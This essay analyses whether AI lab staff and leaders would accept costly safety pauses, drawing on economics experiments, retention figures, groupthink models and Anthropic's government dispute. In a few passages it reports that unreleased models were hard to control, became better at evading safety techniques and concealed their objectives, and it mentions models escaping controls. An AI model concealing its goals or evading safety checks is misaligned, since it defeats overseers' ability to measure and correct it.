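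The best evidence would be a sacrifice that brought the lab no publicity, such as a delay that outsiders learned of years later from court documents. The lab would have to have believed that waiting lowered the total risk, because under the pause condition even a sincere lab may refuse to wait. The three explanations would then imply different behaviour.

| | Mission was only advertising | Mission has faded | Mission has survived |
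|---|---|---|---|
| Makes costly, unpublicized sacrifices before taking commercial capital | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes sacrifices of similar cost afterwards | No | No | Yes |

Testing whether commercial pressure has weakened a lab's mission requires comparing earlier and later decisions that cost about the same. If a lab accepted a $30 million pause in its early years and refuses an $18 billion one now, the higher cost may fully explain the refusal. Researchers could compare decisions of similar cost at OpenAI, or at microfinance lenders that began as charities and later took investors' money.

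A sacrifice that the lab announces can also be informative if it costs much more than the publicity is worth. If news of a $2 billion delay attracts recruits worth $100 million to the lab, a sceptic would have to find another $1.9 billion in benefits to explain the delay as self-interest, perhaps from customers who trust the lab more or from regulators who leave it alone.

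## Whether staff keep to the mission when pay is very high

Staff can make a pause cheaper for a lab only if the lab hires people who care about safety, keeps them, and does not give them a bigger financial reason to oppose the pause. Sceptics expect shares worth millions of dollars to outweigh people's original reasons for joining. Economists have run experiments on parts of this question, mostly with small sums. The labs' own history involves very large sums, but it is hard to separate the motives of their staff.

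### Working harder for a cause

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, used the 2012 American presidential election to measure how much harder people work for a cause they support. They asked college students about their politics and, some weeks later, paid 207 of them to spend 15 minutes addressing and stuffing campaign letters to voters in Ohio. They randomly assigned each student to work for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter. On average, the students completed the following numbers of letters:

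| | $20 only | $20 and a payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the candidate they preferred | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Working for the opponent | 6.3 | 11.8 |

Across both pay schemes, students who worked for their own side completed 72% more letters than students who worked for the other side. Much of the difference came from the third of mismatched students who did no work. Carpenter and Gong also compared both groups with students who had weak preferences, having given neither campaign anything when offered $100 to share. Students working for their own side produced 27% more than this group, and students working for the other side produced 43% less. Few people join an AI lab whose mission they detest, so 27% is a better guide than 72% to what a lab gains by hiring people who believe in its mission.

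The payment per letter raised output by 86% among mismatched students and by only 13% among matched ones, which fits Besley and Ghatak's prediction that a mission can replace part of a bonus. But it also shows that money can buy a good deal of effort from people who dislike the cause, so long hours at a lab that pays extremely well are poor evidence that its staff believe in the mission.

Fehrler and Kosfeld (2012), in *Pro-Social Missions and Worker Motivation*, found weaker effects. When people in a laboratory experiment could choose the mission of their job, they worked no harder than a control group. When people could choose between a job with their preferred mission and another job, about a third chose the mission even when it cost them money, and they worked much harder. *Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* describes a similar result among 246 short-term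 workers. Those who had chosen to work for a social cause outperformed those randomly assigned the same job by about half a standard deviation. Missions thus seem to motivate a minority of people strongly, and an AI lab benefits most if those people seek it out.

Evidence on whether high pay weakens mission motivation is mixed. Carpenter and Gong found no sign that it does. *Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards, 2013) reports an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian nonprofit. At every rate of pay, the employees put more effort into projects that matched their mission, but there was some evidence that high rates reduced their motivation.

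### Accepting less money

A pause requires staff to give up money, and extra effort does not show that they would. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) came closer to testing whether workers would accept less money. Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for tiny paid tasks, and asked 434 workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. A random draw then set the payment, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the job, so they had no reason to overstate their minimum.

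Workers who had read about the company's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, though this difference is only weakly significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. These highly rated workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers if they had not read about the gifts, but only about 1 cent more if they had.

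Burbano repeated the test with a real start-up that was hiring freelancers for data entry. Among 79 bidders, those who had read that the company wanted to be socially responsible asked for $73 on average, compared with $131 for the rest. A few very high bids account for part of this gap, which shrinks to around $30 when Burbano excludes extreme bids and adjusts for the bidders' characteristics.

The workers may not have been altruistic. In the first experiment, the workers who asked for less pay were those who saw the company's charitable giving as a sign that it would treat its own workers well. Burbano tentatively concludes that the message worked mainly by making the employer look trustworthy. A selfish researcher might likewise accept lower pay from a lab with a reputation for care because she expects it to keep its promises to her. The lab would save on her salary, but she would have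 no particular reason to support a pause that protected strangers.

### Whether better rewards attract the wrong people

According to *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a reputation for responsibility also increased the number of applicants by 25% in a field experiment, about as much as a 36% rise in wages would have. But a lab that offers both a mission and very high pay has to worry about whether people are applying for the mission or the money.

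Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, studied this problem in Zambia, where the government was recruiting health workers for remote villages. Recruitment posters promised a chance to serve the community in half of 48 districts, chosen at random, and a career in the health service in the other half. The job was the same everywhere. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied.

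The researchers surveyed 1,585 applicants on how closely they identified with their community. Those who had seen the career poster had better exam results. They scored slightly lower on concern for the community, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. There was no gap among the best-qualified applicants, and the selection panels mostly hired from this group. Health workers recruited with the career poster made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served.

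Ashraf and colleagues explain that able people have good alternatives, so they will take a modest job in a village only if they care about the work. The starting wage was $290 a month. Better prospects helped attract people who were both able and public-spirited, but the rewards were never high enough to attract able people who didn't care about the work.

This reasoning fits OpenAI in its early days, when it reportedly hired researchers for less than Google would have paid. It fails when a lab pays more than anyone else, because a researcher who could earn $2 million elsewhere will join a lab that offers $5 million whether or not she cares about its mission. The career rewards in Zambia also turned out to be remote, as only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for higher professional training by 2019.

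Ashraf and colleagues mention two other studies, which disagree. One found that higher salaries in the civil service attracted better-qualified candidates who were no less public-spirited. The other found that the prospect of higher earnings put public-spirited people off a job at a charity that combined health promotion with selling. The charity resembles a frontier lab more closely than the civil service does, because its staff had both a mission and something to sell.

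### From 30 cents to $2 million

If AI researchers would give up the same share of their pay as the workers on Mechanical Turk, a researcher on $2 million a year would accept about $230,000 less to work for a responsible employer. That is less than half the $500,000 assumed in the earlier example of a lab that keeps its researchers through a pause. But people may not think in percentages, and someone who gives up two cents to feel good about an employer might not give up $230,000. On the other hand, a researcher who is already wealthy may find it easier to give up income than a freelancer who needs the money for rent.

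A pause would also require different things of people than these experiments did. The workers accepted less pay before starting a job, whereas a pause would reduce the value of shares that staff already own and may have made plans for. The students showed their loyalty by doing more work, whereas researchers would have to stop work that many of them enjoy. The experiments are therefore good evidence that some people value a mission and seek out employers who share it, but weak evidence about how the same people would behave with millions of dollars at stake.

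### Who stays at which lab

The venture capital firm SignalFire counted how many people who joined AI labs between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports the results. More recently, the data company Zeki compared how many researchers and engineers were joining and leaving each lab, as reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

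| Lab | Staff still there after two years | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Retention in the first column does not follow legal form. DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, did almost as well as Anthropic, while OpenAI, which was still under a charity's control, did little better than Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire said some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had many long-serving staff ready for a change. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention is hard to judge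 at such small, young labs.

The second column makes fast-growing labs look better at keeping staff, because it counts hiring as well as leaving. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by 97%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, departures came to roughly 7% of the staff Anthropic had at the start of the year and 21% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's lead is still large, but it is threefold instead of fourfold. For comparison, SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts the yearly departure rate of engineers at about 9% in data that mostly cover large technology companies, which keep their engineers without a safety mission.

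The people in SignalFire's figures are also now a small minority of the staff, because when a staff grows by 152% in a year, most of its members joined during that year.

The newcomers might also change what the early employees care about. In *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2016) model a workforce in which some workers enjoy doing a job well and dislike being paid by results, while others are selfish and make an effort only for a bonus. Employers cannot tell them apart, so both kinds end up in the same teams, where colleagues and rewards gradually influence what people care about. Motivation can spread or die out, depending on how firms pay and how many workers were motivated at the start.

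### Loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the shares

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If a safety mission were the main attraction, Meta should have attracted far fewer of them. Five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about the departures mentioned cash from Meta and Microsoft, pre-IPO shares from OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

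Some DeepMind staff did object to a change of purpose. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. These complaints support the idea that people leave when an organization drops the mission they signed up for, but the mission in this case was open-ended science, and the staff did not give safety as a reason.

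Meta's recruiting campaign in the summer of 2025 tested loyalty more directly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. Amodei said Anthropic would not match the highest offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said his employees were staying anyway.

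Suppose an Anthropic employee held $4 million of company shares that she would lose by leaving, and she refused an offer from Meta of $10 million more than her salary. If she expected the shares to triple, staying was worth $12 million, and refusing made financial sense even if she cared nothing for safety. If she expected the price to stay the same, refusing cost her $6 million, so she must have valued something else about Anthropic at least that much, such as its mission, her colleagues or the work itself.

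Refusing turned out to be profitable because Anthropic's value rose many times over, reaching $965 billion by June 2026. In *Anthropic*, a research note for investors published that month, Rolfes (2026) asked what could justify that value. Staff could not have been sure of the rise a year earlier, so some may have believed they were making a sacrifice. Their expectations at the time matter more than the outcome, but nobody recorded them.

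Researchers' moves between labs in 2026 are just as ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. That month John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Someone could have joined then because they believed in Anthropic's mission or because they wanted shares before the listing.

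### What OpenAI's revolt tested

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known case of a lab's staff opposing a decision made in the name of its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes one of the directors who dismissed Altman as later saying that they had wanted to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". The staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and this brought Altman back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board, and their successors came mostly from senior posts in government and the technology industry.

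The staff had a strong financial motive. The pending sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at nearly three times what it was worth a year earlier. Assuming no new shares were issued in between, a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price would have sold for about $2.8 million, but it might have sold for nothing if the company collapsed. Signing the threat also carried little risk. If the board gave in, the sale could go ahead, and if it didn't, Microsoft had offered everyone a job.

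But employees who cared only about the mission might have signed too. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candor without giving the staff much evidence. Employees could reasonably have thought the board was about to destroy an organization they considered safer than its rivals, and scatter its researchers among those rivals. In the terms of the pause condition, OpenAI's chance of winning would have gone to labs that its staff trusted less.

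Their choice of Microsoft doesn't fit this explanation well, because Microsoft is an ordinary company where no charity would have controlled the work. We might expect someone devoted to OpenAI's mission to threaten to resign without offering to carry on under Microsoft. But the threat may have been a bluff, and it worked partly because the alternative looked so bad for the board. Loyalty to Altman or to colleagues would also explain the signatures, without either money or the mission.

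About 40 of the 770 employees did not sign. A researcher who knew how many shares each employee held could compare the holdings of those who signed and those who didn't. If money was the main reason for signing, employees with little to gain from the sale should have been less likely to sign. If the mission or Altman mattered more, the size of their holdings should have made little difference.

Even that comparison would not show how staff would respond to a pause, because the board had not asked them to delay a model or explained what danger a delay would avert. The crisis showed that a board cannot impose a costly decision on employees who are united against it and can get jobs elsewhere. Staff could use the same power against a chief executive who wanted to release a model they thought dangerous.

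### Staff who fear their own models

For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

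The report appeared on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. At least some of the staff evidently still cared about safety despite high pay and a record share sale. Someone who cared only about the share price would be very unlikely to tell a reporter that the company's best products might be too dangerous to sell.

But talking to a reporter anonymously is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. Two dozen people also cannot show what thousands of employees think, especially since the most worried are the most likely to talk. They didn't all want the same thing, either. Some of the debate was about keeping new models inside the companies. This would reduce the labs' revenue, but staff could still use the models to build better ones, so even someone who wanted to win the race might support it. Halting training would put a lab's position at risk as well as its income,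 so people who call for that are accepting a bigger loss.

Some of the concern is also official policy. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models do what people intend, publicly quoted an essay by his chief executive, which said development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. If managers already agree with worried staff, the staff can be heard without risking their jobs or shares, so speaking up does not test their commitment to the mission.

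### After the shares are sold

Much of this uncertainty could clear up once employees can sell their shares freely. Suppose an engineer holds $20 million in shares and expects a pause to lower the price by 10%, which would cost her $2 million. If she would give up only up to $500,000 for the extra safety, she will oppose the pause. After selling nine tenths of her shares, she would lose only $200,000 from the same fall, and she should support the pause.

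If concerned employees had been keeping quiet because they owned shares, support for a pause should grow as they sell. If they never cared about safety, they would have less reason to oppose a pause after selling, but still no reason to ask for one. The lab can undo the effect of selling by granting new shares every year, as large technology companies commonly do.

Departures will be harder to interpret. Someone who stayed only for the money may retire after selling, but someone devoted to safety may also leave, because she can now afford to work for a charity. Where people go would therefore be more informative than how many leave. Researchers who gave up large future grants to do safety work for modest pay would have shown that they valued the mission highly, while those who moved to a careless rival for more money would have shown that they did not.

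A long fall in a lab's share price would be another test, since staying would no longer be the profitable choice. If safety researchers stayed while equally well-paid colleagues on other teams left, the mission would be a likely reason, although the safety researchers might have had fewer job offers.

Economists could also study differences in wealth that have already arisen by luck. When a lab raises money at a much higher valuation, people who joined the month before may have made millions more than people who joined the month after to do the same work. The two groups were probably similarly committed to safety when they arrived. An economist could survey both anonymously on whether they would support a six-month pause. If the earlier group were much more opposed, their shares would be the likely cause.

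## Whether a lab can trust its belief that it is the safer one

Even researchers who would give up millions of dollars for safety will oppose a pause if they think it would let a more dangerous rival win the race. Under the pause condition, that judgment depends on r, the risk of disaster if their own lab wins, and R, the risk if a rival wins. Nobody has measured either risk, so the lab has to estimate both. A low estimate of r and a high estimate of R would justify what its investors and its most ambitious researchers already want to do.

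### How small an error reverses the advice

The lab in the earlier example has a 40% chance of winning and a 10% risk of disaster if it wins, and a pause would lower these figures to 30% and 6%. It should pause if R is below 22%. Suppose R is really 20%, but the lab estimates it at 25%.

| | With the true R of 20% | With the lab's estimate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk if the lab races | 16.0% | 19.0% |
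| Total risk if the lab pauses | 15.8% | 19.3% |
| What the lab should do | Pause | Race |

The lab races because it sincerely believes a pause would do harm. It can also reach that belief by overrating its own safety. If it estimates R correctly but thinks its own risk is 5%, and that a pause would cut this to 3%, it expects a pause to raise the total risk from 14.0% to 14.9%.

A lab that is too optimistic about AI in general, and so halves its estimates of every risk, including its rivals', still concludes that a pause lowers the total. But it expects a benefit of 0.1 points instead of 0.2, so it will give up only half as much for it. An error turns a concern for safety into a reason to race only if it favors the lab over its rivals.

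The mistake in the table adds only 0.2 points to the total risk, because the decision was close. Larger errors do more damage, as in the case of two equally careful labs that each have a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of disaster, but are each convinced that the other's risk is 30%. Pausing alone would lower a lab's chance of winning by ten points and its own risk by four points. Each lab expects such a pause to raise the total risk by 0.4 points, but it would actually lower it by 1.6. If both paused, the total risk would fall from 10% to 6%.

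If all five frontier labs think they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong. The fifth may feel no more certain than the others, so a lab's confidence doesn't help anyone work out which one is right.

### Why colleagues agree

A founder can overrate her lab's safety without being vain. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that people who choose the action they think most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated. For example, two methods of making a model safe might each leave a 15% risk of disaster. The founder's estimate for each method is equally likely to be five points too high or five points too low, and she picks the method that looks safer. On average, she estimates a 12.5% risk for the method she picks and 17.5% for the one she rejects. If a rival uses the rejected method, she will on average think the rival's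 risk is five points higher than her own, although the two labs are equally safe. An error of five points was enough to reverse the advice in the table.

She could correct for this if she gave other people's estimates as much weight as her own. But the people in Van den Steen's model start with different beliefs, and each trusts her own. They also credit their successes to their choice of action and blame their failures on outside events. A lab that reasoned this way would learn little from a safety incident and take a year without one as proof that its methods work.

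Hiring spreads the founder's beliefs through the organization. In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), Van den Steen argues that firms prefer recruits who share their beliefs, because managers trust such people to make the decisions the managers think are right. Colleagues then learn from the same experiences, which brings their beliefs closer still. In another of Van den Steen's models, which Bénabou discusses in *Groupthink* (2013), shared beliefs have the advantage of making staff easier to motivate and coordinate.

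Agreement among colleagues who chose a lab for its safety is very weak evidence that it is the safer one. If 1,000 researchers are evenly divided over which of two labs is safer, and each joins the one she thinks is safer, everyone at each lab will believe theirs is the safer one. People who have worked at both would be better witnesses, so somebody could ask engineers who have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic how the two compare on safety.

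### When ignoring bad news pays

Van den Steen's founders make honest mistakes, while Bénabou models people who decide, perhaps unconsciously, whether to face bad news. The numbers below are illustrative and follow from his formulas.

A team has a project with an 80% chance of being good. Everyone then receives the same news about it. If the news is bad, each member can face it and stop, or explain it away and carry on, which costs her 1 in effort. If everyone carries on, a good project is worth 10 to each member and a bad one costs each member 10. A fifth of this depends on her own choice and four fifths on her colleagues' choices. She also enjoys or dreads the future before it arrives, and that feeling is worth a quarter of the outcome she expects. After bad news, she ends up with the following:

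| | Her colleagues stop | Her colleagues carry on |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the news | 0 | −10 |
| She ignores it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If her colleagues stop, ignoring the news means she loses 1 in effort and 2 through her own contribution to the failure, and gains 2.5 from false hope, so she is better off facing it. If her colleagues carry on, facing the news means she loses 8 through their mistakes and another 2 in dread beforehand. Ignoring it means she loses 1 in effort and the full 10 from the failure, but gains 1.5 from looking forward to the result, which leaves her slightly better off than facing it. Her hope is weaker in this case because she knows her group explains bad news away, so she puts the chance of a good project at only 80%.

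Each member therefore does best by doing what the others do. The team can settle into realism, which leaves everyone at 0, or into denial, which leaves everyone at −9.5. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". In the model, other people's denial makes the truth more painful to face, so denial can spread without anyone bullying dissenters or copying better-informed colleagues.

Let q be the chance of a good project, H and L its value to each member when it is good and bad, and k the share of the outcome that colleagues control. For denial to be able to spread in this way, L must be negative and

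(1 − q)(H − L) < −kL.

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. If colleagues controlled only a fifth of the outcome, the right side would be 2, and the team could not be stuck in denial when realism was also possible. When carrying on helps one's colleagues even after bad news, as in a sports team, their optimism makes the truth easier to bear, so denial also tends to limit itself.

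A dangerous AI project seems to fit the conditions for contagious denial. Staff can't escape their colleagues' mistakes by resigning, because a disaster could reach them as easily as if they had stayed. Shares also tie their money to the lab. Bénabou reports that Enron's employees kept an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, although they could have sold at nearly any point before it collapsed. He also cites a study which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than lawyers and analysts outside the business. The managers apparently believed what they were telling customers. Owning shares in a lab may likewise change what its staff believe, as well as what they want.

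Beliefs also spread from leaders to staff. A chief executive's mistakes usually hurt the staff more than any one employee's mistakes hurt the chief executive, so in the model the staff adopt the leader's attitude to bad news. If the leader takes it for granted that the lab is safer, the staff's agreement adds little evidence that it is. Worse news can shock a group out of denial, but it can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied. Bénabou recommends protecting whistleblowers and dissenters in advance, since everyone may prefer to silence them once the bad news arrives.

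There is good evidence that individuals behave like this. In experiments that Bénabou cites, people underreacted to bad news about their IQ ranking, and people who stood to gain or lose money from a future price made predictions that varied with their stakes, even though they earned more for being accurate. For firms, he had only case studies and official inquiries, such as the one into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Karnofsky describes great pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that their models were not too dangerous, which is at least consistent with the theory.

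However, the model explains a low estimate of r much better than a high estimate of R. A reckless rival is also bad news that nobody can escape, so people who dread the future should play down that danger too. If a lab exaggerates R, the more likely reason is that a high R gives it an excuse.

### "Someone else would do it" as an excuse

Economists have tested such excuses by paying people to let something bad happen to a third party. In the best-known experiment, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013), people could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or refuse and save it. Among those who decided alone, 45.9% took the money. Others traded in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the sellers, 72.2% were willing to let it die for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

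Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, point out that the people who decided alone chose once, while the traders had ten rounds. A seller who accepted €10 or less in any round counted as willing. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

To separate the effects of bargaining and repetition, Bartling and colleagues let students in Zurich choose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some students decided alone and others bargained, and within each group some did so once and others ten times. Repetition lowered their standards, but bargaining did not. This offers little reassurance about AI labs, because a lab has to decide again with every new model whether to pause.

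The replacement argument had little force in these markets, since either trader could save the mouse by refusing to deal. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) studied markets where the argument had more force. Each trade in the experiment cancelled a donation for measles vaccines, and the researchers counted how many participants tried to make trades that earned them a tiny gain and did comparatively large harm.

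| What each participant could trade | Share who attempted such trades |
|---|---|
| One unit | 16% |
| Three units, in a market three times as large | 32% |
| Enough to serve the whole market | 83% |

In the last market, nobody could prevent a trade by staying out, because someone else could always make it. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but when they were replaceable, most traded anyway. In further sessions, Ziegler and colleagues led some participants to expect more competitors to trade, and those participants traded more.

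The traders in the last market may have been reasoning correctly, since staying out would probably not have saved any vaccines. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, come closer to testing whether people adopt the argument because it is convenient. They gave 2,414 Germans choices such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris or a €110 train journey with much lower emissions. Some participants read that the plane would fly anyway and that someone else might take their seat. In the preliminary results, people who read such statements chose the more polluting option more often, especially for travel and clothing, and thought selfish choices were more common. If reading a sentence can shift people's beliefs about strangers in a convenient direction, a lab with billions of dollars at stake may well come to believe the worst of its rivals.

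Clear rules might limit the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In the working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) found that people used this excuse when there was no social norm against the selfish act, but not when a norm condemned it. Bartling (2015), in *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, explained that people with a clear norm seem to look at their own conduct, while people without one look at the final outcome. In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that the data are consistent with this explanation. A norm is not always enough, since the traders Ziegler and colleagues studied broke one that they themselves recognized.

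AI researchers have no settled norm on how many months of testing a model needs, so a lab can easily use its belief that it is the safer one as an excuse not to pause. Anthropic's first scaling policy set its own norm by ruling out that excuse, but the current policy makes the company's decisions depend more on its opinion of its competitors.

Employees can also feel only partly responsible for what they do together. In separate work on groups, Falk and Szech argue that this feeling makes it easier for people to act immorally.

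Supporting a good cause can make people feel entitled to behave badly, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers for a short job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. About 20% more workers shirked when the employer gave to charity. Staff who are proud of their lab's safety research might similarly feel entitled to scrutinize a rushed release less. But the workers in the study cheated an employer over a small job, and people may be more careful when strangers' lives are at stake.

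### Evidence in the lab's favor

Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that people inside the company share the concern about catastrophic risks. These statements are evidence that safety-minded labs are not in denial, since one would expect labs in denial to describe AI as fairly safe.

These estimates show that Anthropic's leaders are not complacent about AI, but they don't separate r from R. A lab with a 40% chance of winning could estimate the total risk at 25% by putting its own risk at 10% and its rivals' at 35%. Anthropic's admissions about its own models are therefore better evidence. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less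 able to measure how well they are aligned. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but employees have also told reporters that they fear their own labs' unreleased models. Bénabou's theory would predict neither the prospectus's warnings nor the employees' statements from a group in complete denial.

A lab may also be right about its rivals. Outsiders can check whether a company publishes a safety policy and lets independent experts test its models. The political scientist Dave Karpf, a critic of Anthropic, is willing to treat Amodei as the "less-bad-AI-guy". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere about safety and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk are not. He still argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, and that nobody should let the industry regulate itself.

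But whether the more careful lab should pause also depends on how much more careful it is. In the first table, the lab is right that its rivals are more dangerous, but it makes the wrong decision because it misjudges the size of the difference. Published policies give little idea whether R is 20% or 25%.

### What outsiders could measure

Independent experts with access to several labs could compare them much better than any lab's staff can. Amodei has proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents, and Anthropic has committed to doing this whether or not others follow. Karpf doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei models the idea on bank supervisors, but they work inside banks because the government requires it. Evaluators paid by the lab's own backers could lose their independence,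 and evaluators paid a fifth of what the lab's staff earn would soon apply for jobs at the lab. If a public body collected a levy from all the labs and used it to fund the evaluators, that would deal with part of this objection.

The evaluators could also measure bias directly by asking researchers at each lab to rate the safety records of several labs, with the names shown to half the researchers and hidden from the rest. If researchers rated their own lab much higher only when they could see its name, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much loyalty affects their judgment. Researchers might recognize some records without the names, which would make the bias look smaller than it is.

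To test their beliefs about the future, labs could each forecast every year how likely particular incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from its controls, are at every lab, including their own. If a lab gave incidents at its rivals an average probability of 25% and they happened in 20% of cases, it would have overestimated by five points, the same error as in the first table. It would take about 250 independent forecasts to distinguish an error of that size from chance. A lab that put its rivals' risk at 30% when it was 10% would find out after a few dozen.

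Nobody can score forecasts of the disaster itself in this way, so the method relies on labs making similar errors about small incidents and large ones. The evaluators would also need to adjust for the number of users, since a lab with more users will have more incidents. Until such records exist, a lab can at least compare its margin with its likely bias. The lab in the first table decided to race because its estimate was three points above the 22% threshold. If people in its position typically overestimate their rivals' risk by five points, it should pause.

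## What labs have done when caution was costly

Outsiders cannot yet check whether a lab is right to think itself safer than its rivals, but they can look at what it has given up. A decision is good evidence of a mission if the lab gave up something measurable for the mission's sake, such as revenue or weeks of its lead, and a company that wanted only profit would have decided otherwise. The relevant loss is the one the lab expected when it made the decision, since luck can make that decision profitable.

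For costly caution to be evidence of a lab's values, the lab must also have had a choice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order presumably cost Anthropic sales, but complying with it is not evidence of the company's values.

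It is hard to rule out profit as a lab's motive for caution, because caution nearly always has some commercial use. It can prevent lawsuits, please regulators and attract recruits. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei has acknowledged that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's sacrifices.

The kind of caution also matters. Refusing a customer costs money but doesn't slow research. Delaying a release costs sales and lets competitors catch up in the market, but the lab can still use the finished model. Only a halt in training directly reduces the lab's chance of winning the race, which is the loss Δ in the pause condition. A lab that turns away customers for years might therefore still never stop training.

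### Refusing a customer

The clearest case of a lab holding to a principle despite the consequences is Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After President Trump's order in February 2026, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely took its side, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Nolan reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

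Anthropic has not said how much business it lost. Its 2025 contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It could lose more revenue from other customers. Anthropic told investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might demand extra contractual protection. If customers who bring in 1% of its revenue left over the dispute, Anthropic would lose about $670 million a year at the third quarter's rate.

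A sceptic could reply that the refusal was good advertising to researchers and to customers who dislike surveillance. Anthropic may also not have expected the government to react so harshly. But it was still fighting in October, when it could probably have ended the dispute by giving way. At the $5 million per recruit assumed earlier, it would need more than 130 extra recruits a year to make up for $670 million.

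The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic would not drop its two limits, but the Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

The replacement argument applied to this decision too. In 2025 the department had also given contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had other suppliers. Anthropic refused anyway, like the people in Bartling and Özdemir's experiments who had a clear norm. Anthropic has no equally clear norm about when to stop training.

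### Holding back a finished model

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, when its model was no longer so far ahead of what was publicly available.

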